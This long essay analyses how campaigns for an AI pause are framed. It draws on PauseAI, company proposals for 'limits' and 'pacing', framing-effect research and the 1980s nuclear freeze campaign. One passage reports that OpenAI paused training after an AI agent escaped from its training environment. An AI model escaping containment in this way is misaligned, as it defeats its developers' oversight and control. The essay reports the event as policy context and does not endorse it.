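PauseAI, a campaign group with members in more than 15 countries, disputes the idea that a more moderate request can win over elites. Da Rui and Fournes argue in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that legislators often accept the argument about catastrophic risk but do nothing, because no voters are pressing them to act and an industry is pressing them not to. At the group's conference in Brussels, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with its position but asked for more public support.

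Fournes, who used to work in finance, compares politicians to fund managers. A manager keeps her clients if she loses money when everyone else does, but is ruined if she loses it alone. A politician who worries about AI has the same reason to keep quiet until enough respectable people have voiced the same worry. This fits the evasive answers Axios received, and Harris and Newsom may well have been waiting to see what others would say. It also suggests that a few prominent endorsements could matter more to politicians than another poll.

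PauseAI says it asks for a pause, even if any organized group of voters would help, because volunteers need one clear demand and won't rally behind a list of carefully qualified policies. The group says it would give up the pause for a better instrument, and that its supporters would strengthen any serious safety policy. It wants a binding treaty and, like Leicht, rejects a lasting unilateral pause. It also lists agreement among elites as one of five conditions for a pause, and leaves most of the work of building that agreement to experts and policy organisations.

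There is still little evidence for this approach. One legislator's remark can't show that public pressure would change votes, and da Rui and Fournes were appealing for donations when they reported it. Their group's largest protest drew 300 people, but the group had spent less than $600,000 in three years, so its size may reflect its budget more than its message.

PauseAI's biggest success with legislators came from a request milder than a pause. Its British branch persuaded 60 policymakers to sign an open letter to Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. The letter accused the company of breaking a promise about safety reporting but did not ask it to pause. By December 2025, more than 100 UK parliamentarians had supported a campaign by the advocacy group ControlAI for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, rather than a pause. Backing these requests doesn't show whether the politicians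 would support or refuse a pause.

Other campaigners think the choice of words is a matter of honesty. Connor Leahy and a co-author identified only as Gabe write that many people in AI safety privately want progress toward human-level AI to stop but publicly recommend something weaker because it seems achievable. They call this lying and argue that it also hurts the cause, because when they ask politicians for a halt, they hear that most safety experts disagree with them. They especially criticize responsible scaling policies, in which a company promises stronger precautions as its models improve. According to Leahy and Gabe, Dario Amodei of Anthropic used these policies to make a moratorium look like the extreme version of an extreme position.

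Critics of Leahy and Gabe's essay answered that campaigning for a second-best policy isn't dishonest. Someone who thinks the minimum wage should be $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it has a better chance of passing, as long as she doesn't pretend that $15 is her ideal. This seems right, but a narrower version of Leahy and Gabe's point is still useful. An expert who recommends audits to a senator can add that she would stop development altogether if she could. If she leaves that out, the senator gets a false idea of what experts want.

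But some experts may be quiet because they don't want a halt. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. These figures may be out of date because AI has advanced so much since then, but at the time it was accurate to tell a senator that experts disagreed about slowing down.

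### Does a radical flank help the moderates?

When some members of a movement make extreme demands or use extreme methods, the others may look reasonable by comparison. Social scientists call this a positive radical flank effect. In a negative one, the extremists discredit everyone who seems to be on their side. Campaigners who doubt that Congress will ever pass a pause sometimes still defend demanding one, because the demand might make testing and audits look like a compromise.

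Two studies provide evidence that the positive effect can occur. The sociologist Herbert Haines found in 1984 that outside donations to moderate civil rights organizations in the United States grew as more militant groups became prominent in the 1960s. The donors included foundations and corporations, so this is evidence about elites, though other events in those years could also have increased their giving. The sociologist Brent Simpson and colleagues tested the effect directly in 2022, in two online experiments with 2,772 participants. People supported a moderate group more when they had also read about a radical group in the same movement. The effect came from radical tactics, such as destroying property, and radical goals alone didn't produce it.

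If that result holds for AI, it weakens this defense of the pause. PauseAI has a demanding goal but deliberately mild tactics. It rejects violence, refuses to ally with groups it expects to encourage violence, and uses its protests to show how many supporters it has. Such a group may not provide the contrast that helps moderates. However, the participants were members of the public. Legislators negotiate over goals as part of their job, so a radical demand could affect them differently.

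Leicht gives two reasons to doubt that the effect will help here. First, the flank needs moderate allies who want a milder version of the same thing, and he sees none. Warner and Fetterman reject the whole idea, and other centrists avoid Sanders's language. Second, moderates would borrow the popular parts of the message, such as jobs, and leave out catastrophic risk. A climate campaigner gains from almost any measure that cuts emissions, but someone who fears losing control of AI gains little from a retraining program.

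The first reason looks too strong. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs a group that favors AI safeguards, said of the White House's plan for very limited regulation, "If they don't get that, plan B is Bernie at the moment." He was warning the administration what it might face if its plan failed, and a moderate can use such a warning to win concessions. Anthropic had given Carson's group $20 million, so at least one well-funded moderate group could benefit from Sanders's bill, although a quotation can't show that anyone in the White House changed course because of it.

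The second reason fits the events of 2026 much better. Several Democrats who wouldn't back a data center moratorium took up related causes. Illinois governor JB Pritzker revoked data centers' tax breaks, and the offices of Senators Chris Van Hollen and Cory Booker pointed to a bill that would make data centers pay their own energy costs. Sanders's campaign may have encouraged this, or the politicians may have been responding to the same angry voters. Either way, moderates adopted the part of his campaign about electricity bills, and none of their measures would make an AI model safer.

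Leahy and Gabe describe how the evaluator ARC presented its version of responsible scaling as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. The demand for a halt therefore helped a more moderate policy look reasonable, as the theory predicts. Leahy and Gabe see this as a defeat, because that policy allows companies to keep building more powerful models.

### "Limits" and "pacing"

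AI companies rarely use the word "pause" for a rule that would bind them, but they do use it for their own decisions. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from its training environment. OpenAI said the pause came "at a real competitive cost", so it wants shared rules that keep cautious companies from falling behind. In August, according to Axios, Altman had already announced a temporary pause in some training. The word seems less threatening in this setting, perhaps because a company that pauses by choice can start again when it likes.

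Altman and Brockman chose the word "limits" for the shared rules. In OpenAI's statement, they call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and propose to restrict how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. They don't say who would check or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, read OpenAI's two principles as a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

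OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a way to measure them a week earlier. As *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the proposal, each company would adopt the limits itself and promise not to cross one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. The headline *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) could instead suggest a rule imposed on the whole industry.

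The measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Suppose that a model reads a passage and, at each step, gives probability p to the word that actually comes next. Its loss is the average of −ln p over the passage, and

perplexity = e^loss

If a model gave every correct word a probability of 1/8, its perplexity would be 8. A better model that gave each one a probability of 1/5 would have a perplexity of 5. Since lower perplexity means better predictions, a limit on capability would be a perplexity that companies agreed not to go below.

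Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, welcomed the idea of shared measures and published its figures. But the proposed measure covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model practices tasks such as writing code and solving scientific problems. A company could stop at the limit in the first stage and then use reinforcement learning to make the model far more capable without changing the measured value. Kaplan objected that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push companies toward more reinforcement learning.

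Anthropic's preferred word is "pacing". Employees of Anthropic and its rivals used it in their joint letter of July 2026, and in September Amodei called for coordination on "pacing the frontier". That month Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies publish how much of their AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how the companies divide their computing power. Anthropic also planned to let outside evaluators monitor these figures from inside the company. Publishing the figures wouldn't slow AI development, but governments would need similar figures to tell whether a company was keeping a promise to slow down.

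Anthropic has also used the word "pause". In a statement that da Rui and Fournes quote, the company said the world would benefit from an "option to slow or temporarily pause" work on the most advanced models. Having the option would not commit anyone to using it, but a useful one would still require agreement on what counts as frontier development and a way for rivals to check on one another, which are among the hardest parts of a pause.

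| Name | What would stop | When it could resume | Who would enforce or check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pause" (2023 letter) | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | After at least six months | Labs at first, then governments if labs didn't act |
| "Moratorium" (Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez) | Building or upgrading AI data centers | When Congress has passed the required laws | The federal government |
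| "Limits" (Altman and Brockman) | Going beyond a capability threshold | When a company shows enough safeguards | Not stated |
| "Common limits" (Pachocki, as described by Kaplan) | Going beyond a set level of loss and other measures | When monitoring reaches a milestone | Each company commits itself |
| "Pacing" (Anthropic's measurements) | Nothing by itself | Does not apply | Outside evaluators would monitor the figures |

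"Limits" sounds the mildest of the names for an actual halt, but it could be stricter than the six-month pause the 2023 letter called for. If the first limit were close to today's models and nobody could show adequate safeguards, development beyond it would stop for years. Limits might never stop anything if the first one were far above today's models, or if companies judged their own safeguards.

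An official comparing these proposals would therefore need to know the number for the first limit and who could enforce it. She might also look at what else the proposers have done. In March 2026, eight months before signing the call for limits, Brockman was among the backers of a political committee campaigning against supporters of strict AI regulation.

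## Whether framing effects last

People who take a survey about an AI pause have to read the message to continue. They usually see only one side and give their opinion a few seconds later. Outside the survey, they might scroll past the same message, hear an opponent's reply that evening, and forget both before they next vote. These differences all make a slogan look stronger in a poll than it would be in a campaign. The communication researchers Lecheler and de Vreese (2019) call framing experiments "mere snapshots of reality" in *News Framing Effects*.

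Many experiments also compare two opposing frames with each other. In a well-known 1997 experiment, Thomas Nelson and colleagues showed people a local news story about a planned Ku Klux Klan rally. One group saw a version that presented the rally as a matter of free speech, and the other saw a version that presented it as a threat to public order. The first group was more tolerant of the Klan. But if one story raised tolerance by five points and the other lowered it by five, the gap between the groups would be ten, twice what a campaigner could gain by using either story. An AI poll that compares the best wording with the worst can exaggerate the gain in the same way.

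### Hearing both sides at once

For *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Chong and Druckman asked adults and college students about a plan to manage urban growth and an extremist group's right to hold a rally. Participants read one argument, several arguments for the same side, or arguments from both sides. Other people had rated the arguments' strength beforehand, so the researchers could pit strong arguments against weak ones.

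Chong and Druckman found that strong arguments generally beat weak ones, even when participants heard the weak ones more often. When each side had a strong argument, the two largely cancelled out. They concluded that competition alters framing effects without eliminating them. If an argument's quality also matters more than repetition in the AI debate, a pause campaign can't make up for a weak answer to the China argument by repeating its slogan.

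*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) gives the best overall estimate, combining the results of 138 political framing experiments. On average, frames had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions, but these effects were small in the more realistic studies, where people saw competing frames. Effects on behavior were negligible.

These labels can be turned into rough percentages. By the usual convention, a medium effect is about half a standard deviation and a small one is about a fifth. Suppose that half the public supports a policy, that opinions follow a bell curve, and that a message shifts everyone by d standard deviations. Support then rises to Φ(d), the share of a standard bell curve that lies below d:

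Φ(0.5) = 69% and Φ(0.2) = 58%

A medium effect would add about 19 points and a small one about 8. Both numbers are probably too high for a slogan about AI. "Medium" and "small" each cover a range of sizes, many of the experiments compared opposing frames, and journals tend to prefer studies that find an effect.

The result for behavior should worry campaigners more, because a pause depends on people who will write to a senator or vote on the issue. It also fits the petition experiment on AI and automation, in which far more people said they would sign than signed.

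### Days and weeks later

In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman extended their design to test messages received at different times, with experiments on the Patriot Act, the 2001 American anti-terrorism law, and on urban growth. Competing messages cancelled out when people read them together, as before. When the messages were days or weeks apart, most people gave more weight to the latest one because the effect of the earlier one had faded.

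The exception was participants who had to judge, as they read, whether each message made them more or less supportive of the policy. They formed an opinion early and tended to keep it, so the earlier message influenced them more. Most people who glance at a headline about superintelligence are unlikely to read it that carefully.

Other researchers have found effects that lasted for very different lengths of time. James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson (2003) found that frames about campaign finance reform had lost their effect after ten days. David Tewksbury and colleagues (2000) found that frames about large hog farms still had a detectable effect after three weeks. Lecheler and de Vreese (2011) retested their participants after one day, one week and two weeks, and found the effect surprisingly durable. In their review, *How long do news framing effects last?* (2016), they report that most studies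 found effects that lasted beyond the first exposure, but that how long they lasted depended heavily on whether people also encountered competing frames.

It would be hard to derive one rate of decay from this literature. Researchers chose different delays, often without explaining why, and Lecheler and de Vreese point out that nobody has established how long an effect must last to matter in politics. They do identify some conditions that seem to make a difference:

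- Negative frames tend to last longer than positive ones. This may help people who warn about AI, but "China will win" is a negative frame too.
- Effects last longer on issues that get little news coverage, probably because people hear less about them between the first survey and the next.
- Repetition seems to make an effect last somewhat longer without making it much bigger.
- A competing frame that arrives within a day of the original doesn't have the advantage that a later one has.

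People outside an experiment also choose what they read. Druckman and colleagues (2012) let some participants pick their own articles over four sessions in three weeks, and these participants repeatedly chose articles that matched their existing opinions. A pause campaign that buys more advertising may therefore mostly reach people who already agree with it.

A study of television advertising provides a useful check because it took place during a real campaign. In 2006, Texas governor Rick Perry's campaign let Alan Gerber and colleagues randomize when and how heavily it advertised in different parts of the state. The researchers interviewed about 1,000 voters a day and found that the advertisements strongly affected voting preferences, but that the effect soon disappeared.

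### What might remain of six points

An illustrative example shows how decay and opposition combine. Suppose that a message raises support for an AI pause by six points when people read it. For the rate of decay, take the experiments of Alexander Coppock and colleagues (2018), who gave people newspaper opinion pieces and found that roughly half the effect remained after about ten days. If the effect keeps halving every ten days, what remains after t days is

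6 × 2^(−t/10)

If Amsalem and Zoizner's labels have their conventional sizes, hearing the counterframe together with the original message cuts the effect from medium (0.5) to small (0.2), which leaves 40% of it. If the counterframe instead comes three weeks later, it is assumed to be as strong as the original message, so it takes away six points and then fades at the same rate.

| Situation | At once | After 3 weeks | After 6 weeks |
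|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody replies | +6.0 | +1.4 | +0.3 |
| Opponents reply at the same time | +2.4 | +0.6 | +0.1 |
| Opponents reply after 3 weeks | +6.0 | −4.6 | −1.1 |

The late reply does the most harm because the original message's effect has mostly faded by then. Opponents of a pause could therefore benefit from waiting until just before a vote to respond. A campaigner who raises and answers the China objection herself would probably gain less support at first but lose less later.

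The example may overstate how quickly the effect fades. In the experiments with opinion pieces, much of the effect remained after a month, so it didn't keep halving. If half of the effect in the example lasted, three points would remain after three weeks without a reply, or 1.2 points if people had heard both sides at the start. But a slogan gives people much less to remember than an opinion piece, which contains a whole argument.

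The example assumes that everybody reads the message, which is too optimistic. If only a quarter of the public read it, the initial gain would be 1.5 points, and about a third of a point would be left after three weeks.

Campaigns can repeat their message. If each repetition restored the full effect, people who saw the message every week would stay between 3.7 and 6 points more supportive. That could be enough to win a referendum, which depends only on opinion on the day of the vote. But a multi-year pause would need support for as long as Congress could repeal it, and opponents would be repeating their message too.

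Small lasting effects also require large samples to detect. With support near 60%, a pollster needs about 1,000 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a six-point difference. To have the same chance of detecting the 1.4 points that remain after three weeks, the pollster needs about 19,000 people per group, all of whom must answer a second survey.

### Why the best message may not win twice

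Campaigns often test many messages and then spend their money on the one that performs best. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) examined how well this works, using one testing company's complete archive of 146 experiments from the 2018 and 2020 US elections. The campaigns had tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people. Because the archive was complete, it included the disappointing results that published research can leave out.

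Some advertisements persuaded people more than others, but the differences were small. Common theories about what makes an advertisement persuasive did little to predict which would do well, and what worked varied with the context. Hewitt and colleagues still think testing is worthwhile because the best advertisement is so hard to predict. Their results give campaigners a reason to test again for each new issue and election instead of relying on what worked before.

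Chance adds to the problem. Suppose that a group tests 20 messages about an AI pause, that their true effects vary with a standard deviation of one point, and that 600 people read each message. The standard error for each message is then about two points. The expected true advantage of a message over the average is

measured advantage × 1² / (1² + 2²)

or one-fifth of what the test shows. With these numbers, the best of 20 messages will typically appear to beat the average by about 4.2 points but really beat it by only 0.8. A consultant who reports the 4.2 isn't lying, but her client will probably be disappointed next time. The jobs messages that did best in the American test of October 2025 are a safer bet as a theme than any single message among them.

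Changing the reason given for a policy may also have no effect. Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath tested this for climate policy in two survey experiments with 1,675 people in total, reported in *Simple reframing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy* (2016). Some versions justified cutting emissions by stressing new technology and green jobs, stronger communities or better health instead of the risks of climate change. AI campaigners consider similar alternatives to extinction risk. None of the alternative climate justifications offered a clear advantage, and Bernauer and McGrath recommended keeping climate risk as the main one.

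Climate change was already a familiar and partisan issue in 2016, so many participants had probably heard about green jobs and made up their minds. The experiments are therefore a poor guide to how a new argument about superintelligence would affect voters today, though they may be more informative about how voters will respond after hearing about superintelligence for twenty years.

### As AI becomes familiar

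Framing, such as the choice between "forbid" and "not allow", has the most effect on people without strong views, so it should affect views on AI less as people form confident opinions.

Framing effects may not shrink steadily as the public learns about AI. Lecheler and de Vreese describe evidence that frames last longest among people with moderate knowledge of politics. People who know very little forget a new argument because they can't connect it to anything they already know, and people who know a great deal have usually heard it before. Some arguments about AI could therefore have longer-lasting effects at first, as the public learns enough to understand them, and lose their force only later.

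Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 70% of Americans call themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in 2024. But these are self-assessments, and someone who uses a chatbot every day may call herself knowledgeable without having heard of a proposal to ban superintelligence.

Public opinion of AI still doesn't look settled. In Gallup's surveys, the share who thought AI did more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026, when a majority (52%) still said it did equal amounts of each. Among adults under 30, the share who saw more harm rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. Gallup didn't test what caused this, but a 20-point rise over two years is much larger and longer-lasting than a slogan is likely to produce. Young people's own experience of AI, or of looking for work, may have mattered more than how anyone described AI.

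Even settled opinions may have little influence on policy while the public gives AI low priority. In the Seismic Foundation's five-country survey of June 2025, people ranked AI below war, unemployment, climate change and mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that elites and institutions mostly determine policy on issues the public doesn't rank highly.

More than a year later, AI was still near the bottom of American voters' list of concerns. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which AI ranked last of 13 issues they cared about. Half of the voters also said AI was moving too fast. A new organization founded by Alex Bores sponsored the poll. The AI industry had opposed Bores in his failed run for Congress in New York, so he would presumably have preferred a higher ranking, which makes this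 one more believable.

The two surveys don't establish a trend, because they covered different countries and lists of issues. Voters may also care about AI even when it ranks last, since someone who fears that AI will take her job might choose "jobs" or "the economy" instead. The September poll was taken before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill and before the White House renamed the technology, so it may have missed a rise in interest during the autumn.

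If AI becomes a leading issue, a slogan may matter less than it does now. Lecheler and de Vreese report that framing effects are weaker when an issue is already prominent in the news. More coverage would also bring more replies from opponents and clearer signals of where the parties stand.

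## The nuclear freeze campaign

Polls on an AI pause go back only to 2023, but the nuclear freeze campaign shows what can happen to a popular call for a halt over a longer period. In the early 1980s, the campaign asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. About seven in ten Americans agreed, but the two countries never signed a freeze. A few years earlier, American pollsters had seen another popular idea run into similar trouble when President Jimmy Carter turned it into a treaty.

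### SALT II in the polls

In June 1979, Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, a treaty named after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. It would have limited each country to 2,250 long-range missiles and bombers, but two-thirds of the Senate had to approve it.

The idea of limiting nuclear weapons by agreement had been popular for years. In a March 1977 Harris poll, 77% favored a new SALT agreement "that would limit the number of nuclear warheads and missiles they can deploy" (Platt 1982, *The Politics of Arms Control and the Strategic Balance*). Support ranged from 67% to 80% in later Harris polls, up to 1979.

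Support for the SALT II treaty looked far lower than support for an arms agreement in general. *The Politics of Failure* (Graham, 1989) collects the results of five 1979 surveys in which NBC News and the Associated Press asked about both. They first asked whether people favored "a new agreement between the United States and Russia which would limit nuclear weapons", and about 70% did in each survey. They then named SALT II and asked whether people had "heard or read enough about it to have an opinion". Only those who said yes gave their view of the treaty.

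| Survey in 1979 | Had not heard enough | Favored SALT II | Opposed | In favor among those who had heard enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 79% | 13% | 6% | 62% |
| April–May | 64% | 26% | 7% | 72% |
| July | 58% | 21% | 17% | 50% |
| September | 54% | 20% | 23% | 43% |
| October | 44% | 25% | 26% | 45% |

In March most people didn't know enough about SALT II to judge it, so the gap between 70% and 13% doesn't show that the treaty's name put them off. In the spring, 72% of those who did know enough were in favor, about the same as for the unnamed agreement. The treaty became less popular than the idea only in the summer. As the public learned more about it between the spring survey and October, the share who hadn't heard enough fell by 20 points, opposition rose by 19 points and support fell by one.

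Carter's pollster, Pat Caddell, believed people who supported arms control talks would support the treaty. Opinion analysts at the State Department warned that these were separate questions. Graham, who worked at the government's arms control agency at the time, thinks the NBC and Associated Press surveys proved the analysts right. A senator who treats 65% support for "an AI pause" as support for a particular bill would be making the same mistake as Caddell.

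In an October 1979 Harris poll, 86% agreed that limits on both superpowers' nuclear arms were vital, and 50% agreed that the Senate should reject SALT II because the Russians would probably break it. At least 36% must have agreed with both statements.

Graham and Platt both blame the way Carter's officials presented the treaty. According to Platt, they called it a modest step toward a better agreement later, which drew attention to its flaws and gave supporters of arms control little reason to fight for it. Graham thinks they talked too much about details. Only about 6% of the public could name an advantage related to the treaty's purpose. It might have helped to emphasize that the Soviet Union would have had to destroy several hundred missiles and the United States none, but the speechwriters left this near the end because military experts thought so few missiles didn't matter.

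The treaty's opponents talked about growing Soviet strength, which already worried the public. Graham estimates that their campaign lowered support by at most 10 points, because support had started to fall before they organized. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter asked the Senate to postpone considering the treaty, and the Senate never voted on it.

Some of those opponents also paid for polls. In March 1979 the Committee on the Present Danger, a group that campaigned against SALT II, had pollsters offer people five statements about the treaty. Only 8% strongly supported it, and 12% would support it despite some disappointment. The largest group, 42%, wanted "more protection for the United States" first. 9% were strongly opposed, and 30% said they didn't know enough. People who chose the popular middle option could ask for a better treaty without rejecting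 this one, so the committee could have reported either 20% support or 9% firm opposition.

The conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly also criticized the other side's wording. In *Public opinion poll on SALT II*, she complained that Harris had found 75% support by describing SALT as a limit on numbers without mentioning that Soviet missiles were larger. Her criticism of this one-sided description was fair, but her suggested rewrite of another Harris question, on nuclear testing, was at least as loaded. It asked about an agreement that would stop American tests and let the Soviets continue.

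### Why campaigners called it a freeze

Many peace groups in the 1970s opposed particular weapons or wanted one country to start disarming by itself. Randall Forsberg, a defense researcher, tried to change this, according to Waging Nonviolence, an online magazine about protest movements. She told a meeting of antinuclear groups that if they asked both superpowers to stop, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you". In 1980 she wrote the four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race".

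A freeze was much easier to explain than SALT II. It needed no table of ceilings for each kind of missile, because both countries would stop where they were. Waging Nonviolence adds that the word suggested cooling down something that was getting out of control, so campaigners could sound constructive instead of merely opposed. "Disarmament", by contrast, would have required people to imagine giving up weapons they thought protected them.

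"Mutual" addressed the fear of stopping alone, and "verifiable" the fear that the other side would cheat. Campaigners put both ideas into the ballot measures. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores*, a November 1982 paper critical of the freeze, Michigan's measure called for a "Mutual Nuclear Weapons Freeze". California's called for a halt "in a way that can be checked and verified by both sides".

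The word "freeze" left some hard questions open. In *The Freeze Debate Heats Up*, a writer for The New Leader criticized the idea's "deceptive simplicity" and pointed out that Moscow might not want to freeze its own weaknesses. Some parts of a freeze would also be harder to verify than others, since satellites can count missile silos more easily than they can see what a factory makes. However, The Texas Observer (1982) reported that American intelligence on Soviet weapons factories was very detailed.

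Groups supported the proposal for different reasons. Quakers and other religious pacifists helped launch it. The Federation of American Scientists endorsed a congressional resolution from Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican. The federation expected the Reagan administration to refuse a freeze but thought proposing one could still be useful. A committee of Roman Catholic bishops called for a halt in October 1982. In a 1983 pastoral letter, which Macmillan's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement* reprints in part, the bishops treated nuclear weapons as a moral question and argued that defending a country couldn't justify indiscriminate killing.

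Support for the freeze might have spread further. Christianity Today's *Evangelicals Are of Two Minds on Nuclear Weapons Issues* reports that, in a Gallup poll commissioned by the National Association of Evangelicals, most evangelicals approved of Reagan's military policies but would accept a freeze under the right conditions. On several key questions, between a quarter and a third of them had no opinion, about 10 percentage points more than in the general public.

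### The rally, the ballots and the House

On June 12, 1982, nearly a million people gathered in New York under the slogan "Freeze the Arms Race — Fund Human Needs". That estimate appears in accounts by sympathizers, but The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Freeze Issue*, a television news program from that autumn, called the gathering the largest demonstration in the country's history.

Ten states then voted on the freeze, and nine approved it, Wisconsin in September and eight others in November. Arizona rejected it. David Cortright, a peace scholar who took part in the campaign, writes for the Kroc Institute that more than 18 million people voted on the freeze in 1982 and 60% were in favor. Waging Nonviolence claims that a third of the national electorate voted on it. That is too high, since about 64 million people voted in that autumn's House elections.

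These votes were not binding. In California, a yes vote only authorized the governor to write to the president and other officials. Voters gave up nothing by supporting the measure, much like people who agree with the abstract statements in many AI polls, though the voters had at least heard both sides campaign.

Congress was more divided. In August 1982 the House voted 204 to 202 to back Reagan's own negotiations instead of a freeze. In mid-March 1983 it put off a decision on a freeze resolution, and opponents thought they had won. A letter of March 21, held at the Reagan Library, congratulates Leonard Holihan, chairman of the Counter Freeze Committee, for stopping the movement "in its tracks" in the House. But on May 4 the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149.

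This victory was weaker than it looks from the vote count. Members had amended the resolution so that a freeze would lapse unless reductions followed within a reasonable time. Three weeks later the House voted to release money for testing the MX, a new nuclear missile that a freeze would have stopped. That October the Republican-controlled Senate voted 58 to 40 to set the freeze aside.

### From 72% to 30%

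*US public yes on freeze, no on Soviet advantage* (The Christian Science Monitor, 1982) reports on a May 1982 poll for CBS News and The New York Times. In the poll, 72% supported freezing the US and Soviet nuclear arsenals at their present levels, but only 30% would support a freeze that gave the Soviets an advantage in nuclear strength.

The pollsters also asked about cheating. They asked people who favored the freeze or had no opinion, 79% of the sample, whether they would still want it if either country could cheat "without being detected by the other side". They asked people who opposed it or had no opinion, 28% of the sample, the reverse, whether they would favor a freeze if each country could catch the other cheating. The two groups overlap only in people with no opinion, so their share of the sample was

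79% + 28% − 100% = 7%

That leaves 72% in favor and 21% opposed, or 77% in favor among people who took a side. At the ballot box, 60% voted in favor, about 17 points lower. The ten states may not have been typical of the country, and midterm voters differ from the general public. But a drop of that size is also consistent with a popular idea facing organized opposition.

Support fell by 42 points when people had to assume a Soviet advantage. Opponents might not have moved as many people by claiming that the Soviets were ahead, because the pollsters presented the advantage as a fact, while in a campaign people could doubt the claim or hear a reply. The poll does show that most supporters wanted an equal freeze, so a campaigner who left out "mutual" would have been describing a policy those supporters opposed. The threat of China reduced support for AI limits by only 16 points in the survey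 by America's New Majority Project, but its pollsters didn't ask people to assume that limits would put China ahead.

The Roper Organization compared arguments for and against a freeze in April 1983, using separate samples. These were the most and least convincing on each side, by the share who found them very or somewhat convincing:

| Argument | Convincing |
|---|---|
| For: a freeze would leave more money for social and economic programs | 64% |
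| For: it would reduce international tension and the threat of nuclear war | 58% |
| For: it would encourage the Soviets to agree to reductions later | 36% |
| Against: the Soviet Union can't be trusted to comply | 66% |
| Against: no deal while the Soviet Union expands, as in Afghanistan | 66% |
| Against: it would remove the Soviets' reason to negotiate reductions | 46% |

The average argument against the freeze convinced 58% of respondents, and the average argument for it convinced 47%. The most convincing argument for the freeze was about money at home, which the organizers of the New York rally had put in their slogan. Roper found that the objection that neither country would know whether the other was complying convinced 53%, fewer than the objection that the Soviets were untrustworthy. The word "verifiable" may therefore have answered the weaker objection, since inspectors can find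 violations but can't make people trust the other government.

These results don't measure how many supporters changed their minds. A person can find an objection convincing and still think a freeze is worth the risk.

### Reductions, build-down and "Star Wars"

Reagan argued that the Soviets were ahead and that a freeze would be dangerous. His defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, claimed that it would invite a nuclear attack. Reagan also called for both countries to have fewer weapons, which sounded more ambitious than a freeze. Time's *Congress and the White House agonize over arms control* quotes him as saying at a televised press conference in the spring of 1982, "My goal is to reduce nuclear weapons dramatically."

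Reagan's administration replaced "limitation" in the name SALT with "reduction" and called its negotiations START. It proposed that each country cut its warheads by about a third. In a Harris poll that May, 82% favored a deal in which the Soviets gave up their lead in land-based missiles and the United States held back on submarines, bombers and cruise missiles. That is 10 points more than supported the freeze in the CBS and New York Times poll, but Harris described the deal as ending a Soviet advantage. Neither poll made people choose between the two plans, so they could support both.

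Senators Henry Jackson and John Warner borrowed the campaigners' call for a "mutual and verifiable" freeze, but theirs would begin only after both countries had reduced their arsenals to equal and much lower levels. In practice, the United States could go on building new weapons until the two sides had agreed on the cuts. The Congressional Research Service (1982) recorded that members of Congress had introduced many resolutions with the same or similar aims, so a legislator could tell voters that she supported a freeze without supporting Forsberg's.

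Early in 1983 Senators William Cohen and Sam Nunn proposed a "build-down". In its simplest form, a country would destroy two old warheads for every new one it deployed. If a country has N warheads and adds k new ones, it ends up with

N + k − 2k = N − k

Under a "build-down", a country with 10,000 warheads could deploy 1,000 new ones and finish with 9,000. The name was accurate because the total fell, but the plan allowed countries to make new and better weapons, which a freeze would have banned. Reagan added a version of the plan to his negotiating position that October.

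On March 23, 1983, Reagan proposed a defense that could stop nuclear missiles in flight. He called the program the Strategic Defense Initiative. Senator Kennedy attacked it the next day as a "Star Wars" scheme, and by 1985 pollsters were using that nickname in their questions. Nobody seems to have tested whether it lowered support. The name implied the idea was a fantasy, but in a December 1986 poll for the Los Angeles Times and The Economist, the most common reason American opponents gave was cost (31%), ahead of the belief that it wouldn't work (25%).

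Graham thinks missile defense suited public opinion from the start, because for about forty years most Americans had believed that the country could build a defense against nuclear weapons, even though most experts disagreed. In his view, Reagan "killed the nuclear freeze movement" by finding the part of the issue on which the public already agreed with him. The dates fit this poorly, since the House passed its freeze resolution six weeks after the speech. In September 1984 the research firm Abt Associates asked how much each of nine measures would reduce the chance of nuclear war, or already had. For a freeze, 29% answered a "great deal", the highest share for any measure, compared with 11% for ratifying SALT II. The lead over a few other measures was too small to mean much, but people hadn't lost interest in a freeze.

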